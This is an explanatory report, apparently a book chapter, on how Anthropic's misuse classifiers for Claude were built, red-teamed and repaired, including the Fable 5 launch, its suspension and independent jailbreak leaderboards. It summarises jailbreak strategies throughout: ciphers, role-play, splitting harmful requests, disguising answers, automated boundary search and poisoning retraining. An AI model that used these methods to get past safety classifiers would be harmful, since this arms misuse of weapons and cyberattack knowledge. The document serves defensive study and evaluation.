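Anthropic has built safety classifiers to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This task is narrower than that of the four detectors Nasr and colleagues defeated, which looked for suspicious text in general. A safety classifier is a separate model or probe that screens requests, answers or the main model's internal activity and blocks whatever it classifies as dangerous. Outsiders have spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers since 2024. These attacks provide unusually good evidence of how well the classifiers withstand attackers who adapt.

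Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first system in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They designed it mainly to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on most harmful requests in a field. They reasoned that a person without scientific training who wanted to make a weapon would need detailed, correct answers to many questions and couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten would be of little use to that person, so the greater danger is one that works on nearly all of them and effectively removes the safeguards.

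### Turning a written list into training data

The method starts with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the classifiers should allow and forbid. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The developers then produce the training data and train the classifiers as follows:

1. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers.
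2. Programs vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks writes new attacks, some of them spread over several messages.
4. The developers train one classifier on requests and another on answers. They add ordinary harmless text so that the classifiers don't learn to block too much.

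The answer classifier has to work while Claude is still writing, because users see the words as they appear. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Its training minimises

> λ × (error in predicting the next token) + sum over t of (error in p(complete answer is harmful | first t tokens))

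The first term, which has a fixed weight λ, preserves the classifier's general language ability. During training, p gradually becomes the highest estimate so far, because the system does not resume an answer once it has stopped it.

This is still adversarial training, because the classifiers learn from attacks paired with the correct verdict, but Claude itself doesn't change. The training therefore can't make Claude worse at writing or reasoning, although the classifiers can block harmless requests. When a new danger appears, developers can rewrite the list and retrain the classifiers without retraining Claude. Sharma and colleagues had first tried training the model itself on successful attacks, but found that what it learned did not reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

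They later replayed a sample of attacks from a private bug bounty. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model without refusal training and 14% against the normal model. Adding the request classifier cut this to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The starting rates were low, probably because many attackers had reworded the questions until they were barely harmful.

### The private bounty

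Anthropic ran the bounty through HackerOne, which organises such programmes. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and probably about 4,700. A program compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards, and counted it as a success if its score for detail was at least half of theirs.

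None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions at that level, though nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained answers to more than five. But this prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a usable product.

Many of the best attacks exploited the grading. Participants reworded a question until it seemed innocent, or asked for very long answers that scored points because of their length. One participant's apparent universal jailbreak relied on a bug in the surrounding software, which a test of the classifier alone would have missed. The bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response.

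Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues offer a partial reply, using a model meant only as an illustration. If a project has ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6 to the 10th power, or about 0.6%. But this assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't try again with another jailbreak.

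### The automated test and the public challenge

To make the system usable, the researchers trained new classifiers from a smaller model, with a longer list of permitted content and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post published with the paper, describes a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Claude alone blocked 14% of them, and Claude with the classifiers blocked more than 95%. Sharma and colleagues report similar results for jailbreak techniques they had left out of the training data.

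The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run Claude. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. A similar system that covered all four kinds of weapon refused about 1.74% of traffic. The attacks in the test also did not adapt to the classifiers, and the researchers had used their jailbreak collection to set the classifiers' thresholds, which may have made the blocking rate look slightly better than it was.

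In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get Claude, guarded by the classifiers, to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the attempt, over more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One had a universal jailbreak, and another had a borderline one that needed substantial changes for some questions and had to include parts of the answer to the last. The most successful strategies used ciphers, role-play, harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and prompt injection. These techniques were all familiar, so the winners had apparently found versions that the training didn't cover.

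The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them as attacks came in. But participants had only seven days, and a determined group could take much longer.

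Anthropic then invited participants from the earlier bounty to attack an updated version, offering up to $25,000 per universal jailbreak. In May 2025, it deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4, as part of a plan that also included detecting jailbreaks and improving the defences in response.

### Harm that neither classifier could see

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses found in further testing. Attackers could break a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, scatter them through a longer text such as a computer program, and have Claude put them together. They could also get Claude to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings" or writing in riddles.

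The training data had included ciphers and attempts to agree on a code with the model, but evidently not enough of either. More examples would have done little to improve the answer classifier, however, because it had no access to the request. An answer about food flavourings looks harmless without the request that explains what the phrase stands for.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore used a single "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the request. They gave the existing request classifier the whole exchange as input. In human red teaming, the rate of serious breaches per attempt fell by about half, but the classifier used 50% more computation. It had no special training for this task, so the improvement came from the additional input.

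Complicated jailbreaks can also make the model less capable. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. This partly reassured defenders, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest jailbreaks now reduce the most capable models' performance very little.

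### Probes and the two-stage design

To save computation, the researchers divided the screening into two stages. A small classifier screened every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a larger one, which determined whether they were blocked. Many false positives were acceptable in the first stage because the small classifier couldn't block anything itself.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that reads Claude's own activations:

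> p(harmful) = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations from all of the model's layers at one token, W and b are numbers learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion operations.

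The probe needed an unusual loss function because each training label applies to a whole exchange, and harmful and harmless exchanges can begin with the same words. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate of harm towards 50% throughout that shared beginning. The researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger it, and gave most weight to the places where its estimate of harm was highest. The probe could then rate the beginning as harmless and still learn from what followed.

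On about 7,000 stored exchanges from red teaming, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two made different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines the outcome.

The table compares four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with each of those answers scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's.

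| Design | Computation (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small and large classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic, the system adds only about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The reduction in computation is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain, because the vulnerability counts are so small and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards during testing. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12%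 chance of one or none.

A bounty may also miss what more specialised attackers can do. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that made the third design answer all the questions in detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activity is harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final answer. This is plausible, but Circuit Breakers also work on a model's activations, and adaptive attackers defeated them.

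*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tests a probe on long sessions in which AI agents write code and use tools. An outside red team had succeeded at least once on 77 of 88 harmful behaviours. The probe missed at least one success on 16 of those 77, and it wrongly flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless sessions. Probes can evidently recognise many, though not all, attacks from outside their main test set.

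### Monitoring across many requests

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's post *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* announced an automated method that had produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, including Anthropic's classifiers. The institute doubts that better classifiers alone can stop this method, and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions and using several layers of defence.

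Such monitoring can detect the many refusals that an automated search needs to learn from, which an attacker can't easily avoid. A classifier that judges each exchange separately has no record of these earlier attempts. The institute's accounts were exempt from bans, whereas a normal account would probably have lost access after so many blocked requests. The method also took months to develop, and both Anthropic and OpenAI built specific countermeasures before the institute published it. An ordinary criminal would therefore have had a much harder time, but the result shows that 1,736 hours of human effort is a poor guide to what an automated search can find.

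*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests watching for users who keep submitting slightly different versions of a refused request. Sudden changes in what a user seems to want may be another warning sign.

Monitoring can also help when no single request looks suspicious. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) addresses attackers who try to copy a model's abilities by sending it many ordinary-looking questions. The detector converts a batch of recent questions into embeddings and measures how far their distribution differs from that of past harmless traffic. It worked on fourteen combinations of attack and normal traffic, including batches that mixed several users, which is encouraging because an attacker can spread requests over many accounts. But the paper doesn't test jailbreaks, and a patient attacker might send too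 few requests to shift the distribution noticeably.

Anthropic says it combined Claude Fable 5's classifiers with access controls, safety training and later monitoring.

### Retraining from a single example

Monitoring is more useful if the developer can quickly repair the weaknesses it reveals, and existing classifiers often need such repairs. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested the widely used LlamaGuard, which blocked 72% of plainly harmful requests but only 12% to 50% of jailbreaks of three kinds that weren't in its training data.

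In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how well a developer could repair a classifier after seeing only a few examples of a new attack. They took six jailbreak strategies, including ciphers, role-play and conversations that gradually become more harmful. For each strategy, they gave a language model one successful example and had it try to write 1,000 similar attacks on other harmful topics. They then trained a classifier on these and on harmless requests, and used it to guard three language models.

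The retrained classifier cut the success rate of the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. The researchers had also prepared a variant of each strategy. For example, if the training attacks used a simple letter-substitution cipher, the variant used Morse code. The variants' success rate fell by a factor of more than 15. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

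Most of the benefit came from the generated attacks. When the researchers repeated the one original example, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time on average across both tests, compared with 1.3% when they used all the generated variants. Among the other repairs they tried, text-matching rules worked well on the original strategies but much less well on the changed ones, probably because the rules relied on particular wording.

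### Whether fast repair can replace advance robustness

Peng and colleagues propose rapid response as an alternative to seeking a defence that resists every attack from the start. The idea is attractive because no such defence exists for language models. Anthropic included rapid response in its May 2025 plan for protecting its models. The public challenge would have been harder for attackers if Anthropic had retrained the classifiers every evening.

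However, their experiments assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it. When the classifier misses an attack, it doesn't alert the developer, so somebody else has to notice. Outside researchers often do, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that they lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposes that government agencies collect reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and try them on other companies' models. How urgently they respond would depend on how many kinds of request a jailbreak unlocks, whether it works in long tasks, how dangerous the answers are and how easily other people can copy it.

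Fixing a vulnerability quickly can't take back answers the model has already given, and Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer could do serious harm. It suits misuse that needs a long series of exchanges, since the developer may be able to intervene partway through. Weapons development probably needs such a series, but an attacker with a secret universal jailbreak could collect many of the answers before anyone reviewed the traffic.

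Attackers can also respond to the repair. The changed attacks in the experiments existed before the retraining, and nobody searched for weaknesses in the repaired classifier. The fifteenfold reduction is therefore good evidence that retraining helps against close variants, but weak evidence that it helps against an attacker who adapts. KataGo lost to retrained attackers even after its developers had trained it on the attacks they knew. The UK institute describes its own method as a general algorithm, so blocking the jailbreaks it has already produced may not stop it from finding more. Attackers can also target the repair process itself. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) submitted jailbreaks that corrupted the retraining and made the new classifier block harmless requests or miss later attacks.

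Fast repair therefore works best when the original defence is already strong. If each new jailbreak takes an expert 30 hours and sets off hundreds of alarms, a developer who retrains within a day has a reasonable chance of keeping up. If the classifier fails within minutes and without any alarms, the developer may not learn what to repair until the attacker has finished.

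## Claude Fable 5: what testing before release found and missed

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its new classifiers had a harder task than the earlier ones, which had to stop Claude from answering questions about weapons. The new classifiers also had to stop an AI agent from helping people break into computers, without hindering programmers who wanted it to fix their own code. These two kinds of work often look alike because attackers and defenders both start by searching for flaws.

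Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for both models, Mythos 5 lacks Fable 5's extra safeguards and went only to vetted partners that defend important software. In one test, models had to turn known crashes in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits, which use a flaw to make software do what the attacker wants. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, previously the most capable Claude model on general release. The extra safeguards were meant to keep the public from using this added ability.

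### The safeguards around Fable 5

The safeguards follow the two-stage design of Constitutional Classifiers, with a probe on the model's activations and a separate classifier. Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers adversarially, using harmful exchanges, versions of those exchanges altered to resemble jailbreaks, and new attacks from its automated red teamers. The training focused mainly on long tasks in which the model uses tools.

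When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, it usually goes to Opus 4.8 instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported at the launch that the same happens with certain requests about biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities. The user therefore still gets an answer or a refusal from a good model, but one much worse at writing exploits.

Anthropic divides security work into four groups. Its classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits or breaking into a client's systems with permission. They are meant to allow benign work, such as debugging. The fourth group, low-risk dual use, includes finding flaws that other models can also find. Anthropic would like to allow much of this work but blocks a large part of it as a "safety margin", so that a jailbreak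 that gets slightly past the classifiers still does not enable anything dangerous. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and Anthropic expected it to frustrate users.

The safeguards worked well when nobody tried to get around them. They flagged 407 of 410 runs of a benchmark on exploiting Chrome's JavaScript engine. This took 27 turns on average, out of a possible 300, so the model could have done some of the work before a run was flagged.

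### What testers tried before the launch

For the red teaming, Anthropic wrote realistic attack tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability or building a self-spreading program. It chose tasks that the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so if Fable 5 failed, it was probably because of the safeguards and not a lack of skill. Besides universal jailbreaks, the testers looked for task-specific ones, which work for only one task.

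| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two task-specific ones |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then parts of longer attacks |
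| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | Failed to create ransomware |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | Completed no tasks |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |

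The automated attacker gives the clearest evidence that the safeguards had improved, because Anthropic ran it on several models. It was a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training. It could split a task into small pieces and return to an earlier point in the conversation when the classifiers blocked it. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, each with its usual safeguards, compared with 5% on Fable 5. However, Anthropic had built this attacker as part of its work on the classifiers, which it trained on attacks from automated red teamers. The 5% may therefore partly reflect training against similar attacks, as with GPT-Red and GPT-5.6.

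The unnamed partner and the UK institute tested much the same safeguards and got very different results. The partner tried public jailbreaks, and none of them worked. The institute's red teamers developed their own, and within a few hours they got the model to answer individual questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. This is the familiar gap between static and adaptive attacks, although the partner and the institute may also have asked the model for different things.

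The institute warned that these were interim results from a shortened testing period. Its staff had to adapt their methods to long tasks, so the hours they needed do not measure Fable 5's robustness and cannot be compared with the institute's results for other models. A longer test could only have found more, and the institute was still improving its attack when Anthropic released the model.

Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but hadn't promised that they would be unbreakable. The results roughly fit that expectation for universal jailbreaks, but not for narrower ones. A count of universal jailbreaks understates the importance of Trajectory Labs' Firefox exploit, because the safeguards should stop the model from writing such exploits. The firm needed a custom program, repeated attempts and five days just to adapt its method to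 the final version of the safeguards.

### What 100,000 failures can prove

The most striking figure is the public bounty's 100,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. Suppose that each attempt independently has the same chance p of producing one. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^n. The highest plausible value of p, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

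> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

For 100,000 attempts, p is about 0.003%, or one in 33,000. If the true rate were any higher, 100,000 failures in a row would have had less than a 5% chance. The 2,000 submissions in the private bounty, which tested Fable 5 itself, give a looser limit of 0.15%.

Even a success rate of 0.003% would leave the model poorly protected against someone who can automate the attack, because another 100,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one universal jailbreak.

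The calculation also wrongly assumes that the attempts were independent. Making 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours allows an average of 36 seconds each, so many must have been small changes to the one before. When an idea fails, its close variants will probably fail too. If the attempts had contained only 300 different ideas, the limit would be 3/300, or 1% per idea. Nobody knows how many different ideas there were, so the right limit can't be calculated.

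Attackers also don't try things at random. Suppose a jailbreak needs ten tricks, and for each trick one guess in a hundred is right. Someone who guesses all ten at once has one chance in 10^20 of succeeding on each attempt, and would almost certainly fail 100,000 times in a row. But someone who can tell when each trick has worked needs only about 100 guesses per trick, or about 1,000 in all. A system can therefore withstand a huge number of random attempts and still be broken by an attacker who makes far fewer but learns from each one.

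The bounty's rules made such a search difficult. Participants had no direct programming access to the model, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. They also attacked Opus 4.8 as a stand-in for Fable 5. It had the same classifier, but its probe had to be trained on Opus 4.8's activations and so differed from Fable 5's. The private bounty used Fable 5, but strict identity checks and a short schedule limited the number of attempts.

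Trajectory Labs' other experiment is more informative about automated search. The firm spent roughly five days applying Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the UK institute's method that had beaten Anthropic's earlier classifiers. It got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, although the institute had needed months to develop the method.

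### The Amazon report and the export order

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced models.

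According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit one. On the day of the order, Anthropic understood the method to be essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

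Testing before the launch had found more serious problems than this bypass. The UK institute had already obtained answers about exploitation, and Trajectory Labs had obtained a Firefox exploit. But the bounties rewarded people for completing attack tasks, so they gave no reason to report an ordinary defensive request that produced something an attacker might use. The US government also took part in red teaming before the launch, but learned of the bypass from somebody else's report.

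### Whether the bypass was serious

Anthropic's main argument is that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its own tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could produce the exploit demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had bypassed the classifiers only within their safety margin, where they block routine defensive work as a precaution.

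Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also argues that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so a rule of recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would halt practically all new releases. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

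The government's reasoning is hard to judge because its letter gave no specific details of its concern, but Anthropic's documents suggest why officials might have worried. Exploit development is on the list of high-risk uses that Fable 5 should block, and the model had produced a demonstration of an exploit. Weaker models could do the same, so this output was of little use to an attacker, but the technique might still have worked on a harder target, where Fable 5's extra ability would matter. Anthropic had also justified releasing such a capable model to the public by the strength of its safeguards, so any bypass raised the question of what else would get through.

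A worldwide shutdown looks out of proportion to what the Amazon researchers obtained, based on the published evidence. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion.

A similar argument had begun before the order. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 shortly after its release and published screenshots of answers on sensitive subjects. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that persuading the model to continue after a refusal does not disable the separate classifiers. Getting past the model's refusals is a jailbreak by the ordinary definition, but a much smaller achievement than getting past the classifiers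 to something dangerous.

### Scoring a jailbreak

To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft asks four things about a jailbreak:

- *Capability gain.* How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available? The top score is for output that matches a domain expert's or greatly speeds up an expert's work.
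- *Breadth.* On how many different targets, tasks or types of attack does it work?
- *Ease of weaponization.* Once somebody knows the technique, how much skill and effort do they need to turn it into a working attack?
- *Discoverability.* How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? One that is already public gets the full score.

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They can raise it, for instance, when a narrow technique has uncovered a serious flaw in widely used software or when no quick fix is possible.

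If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a famous software vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have scored as severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Based on Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the bypass in that report would probably be CJS-0 too.

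Measuring a jailbreak's gain over existing tools is sensible, because one that adds nothing to what attackers already have does little harm. But whenever one company releases a more capable model with weak safeguards, the baseline rises, and jailbreaks of other companies' models are rated less severe. Using the scale also requires someone to judge what other tools can do, and in June the developer of the jailbroken model ran that comparison itself.

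### The repair and the promises to the government

While the models were offline, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier on the behaviour in the Amazon report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small share of cases the model may still give some information, but Anthropic says it is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

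The 99% figure applies to one known technique, after training aimed at that technique. The earlier experiments with rapid repair suggest that such training also helps against close variants, but Anthropic published no figure for variants of this technique. The new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, which is a drawback for a model that many people use to write software. Anthropic did not say how much more often, but said it would refine the classifier to reduce these false positives.

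On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also opened a programme for outside researchers to report cyber jailbreaks, which should help address the lack of a safe reporting route that AI Frontiers criticised.

At the same time, Anthropic promised the government that designated agencies would get expanded early access to any model that materially advances abilities important to national security, and to that model's safeguards. The agencies can run their own tests before the broad release, with help from assigned Anthropic staff. Anthropic will also tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and share the fixes for independent testing. It promised computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and support for a voluntary industry-wide security standard.

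Access to the safeguards matters as much as access to the model, because the unguarded model shows only what an attacker could gain, while the safeguards determine how hard that is. But these are promises by Anthropic, and they do not settle what happens if it disagrees with government testers about a release. They build on nearly two years of cooperation on such testing, which did not prevent the conflict in June.

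### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

Nearly all the evidence so far came from Anthropic or testers it had invited. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit whose staff include people who attacked KataGo, ran an independent comparison. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested the flagship models of four companies with the same attacks, including Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after the repair.

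The researchers started from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three of the blocks carry the harmful request, for example by leaving a gap in an invented technical document for the model to fill. The others add something to the request (such as a false claim of authority), convert the text into another form, or send a fixed follow-up message. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500.

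The researchers called a combination universal if it passed three rounds of testing in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. It had to work on at least four of eight harmful requests in the first round, at least half of 24 new ones in the second, and at least 75% of all 72 requests in the field in the third.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
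|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal against Grok 4.5. In the cyber field alone, finding one cost about $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The expert had not adjusted the combinations to any particular model, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

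The 3/n rule suits this experiment much better than the bounty, because a program chose the 1,000 combinations more or less at random. Since none succeeded, probably fewer than 0.3% of the possible combinations are universal jailbreaks for Fable 5. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so many working combinations could still exist. Likewise, the $14,000 figure is an estimate of the least an attacker would probably have to spend with this method, and is a poor guide to the cost of a cleverer one.

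On 600 answers that human judges also graded, the automated graders missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, so the true numbers for Grok and Gemini may be higher. The graders checked whether an answer was relevant and detailed, but not whether its instructions were correct.

A more important limit is that every attack was static. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise an attack according to the model's replies, such as GCG and Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running them on so many combinations would have taken too much computation. They also tested the models only in chat, without tools or long tasks. Most of Anthropic's red teaming covered such tasks, so "universal" means something different in the two sets of results.

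The test also can't distinguish between the strongest models, so the leaderboard is better at exposing weak safeguards than at measuring strong ones. The researchers had also found no universal jailbreaks in Opus 4.8, which they tested two weeks earlier. Yet Anthropic's adaptive automated attacker completed 57% of its tasks on Opus 4.8 and 5% on Fable 5.

FAR.AI seems to have intended this. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art defences, so that no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks reliably gets dangerous help. The leaderboard's launch post calls the standard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", since a model that passes may still be insecure. A model that fails has weaknesses that other companies have already fixed with publicly described methods, including filters on requests and answers, monitors of the model's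 reasoning and activations, and training the model to prioritise the developer's instructions over the user's.

Strengthening a model's defences in one field may not help in others. Ten of the red teamer's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse in the other four fields. Such weaknesses matter beyond one company's customers, because an attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can try another model.

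### How long it takes to break a model

For the best-defended models, the time skilled attackers need to break through is a more useful measure than the share of attempts that fail. It accounts for attackers who learn as they go, and it shows roughly how long a developer has to notice them. It still depends on who the attackers are, what tools they have, and what they count as success.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute describes real progress in making models harder to jailbreak, though the institute has still broken every model it has tried to test. Davies attributes the progress to developers' effort and investment, and has not seen evidence that models become robust mainly by getting smarter. Some people had expected more capable models to understand the situation well enough to refuse.

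FAR.AI's results support this explanation. All four companies' models were highly capable, but some cost hundreds of times as much to break as others. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch.

### Later claims, new versions and the November pause

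Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 on 30 June, and FAR.AI found none in July. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, claimed to have lesser ones. It said it already had eleven when the June bypass made headlines, and expected more once the model returned. The number doesn't show whether any of them were useful to an attacker, and 0DIN's business is collecting jailbreaks. But the claim is consistent with the pre-launch tests, in which skilled testers took anywhere from a few hours to several days to find narrow jailbreaks.

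Anthropic still divides its models into guarded and unguarded versions. Its *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity for the general version. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.

In November 2026, Anthropic decided that its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, announced several measures in response. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" required. The company had also limited its own staff's use of one new model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

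The classifiers may not have become easier to fool. A jailbreak that takes five days and yields one exploit may be tolerable on one model, but on a stronger model the same effort gives the attacker more. Safeguards therefore have to improve as models get stronger to keep the risk constant.

The pause is also the clearest case here of a developer delaying a release because of an unsatisfactory result. In June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 while the UK institute was still extending a partial jailbreak. It has since given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, what CyberScoop describes as "employee-like access" to its models, which should let them test for longer than the few days before a launch. Amodei also wants legislation that requires testing and auditing, and suggested that a federal centre could have the power to decide when a pause is needed. For now, Anthropic decides when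 its classifiers are good enough to end the current pause.

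## Backdoors planted in training data and the search for them before release

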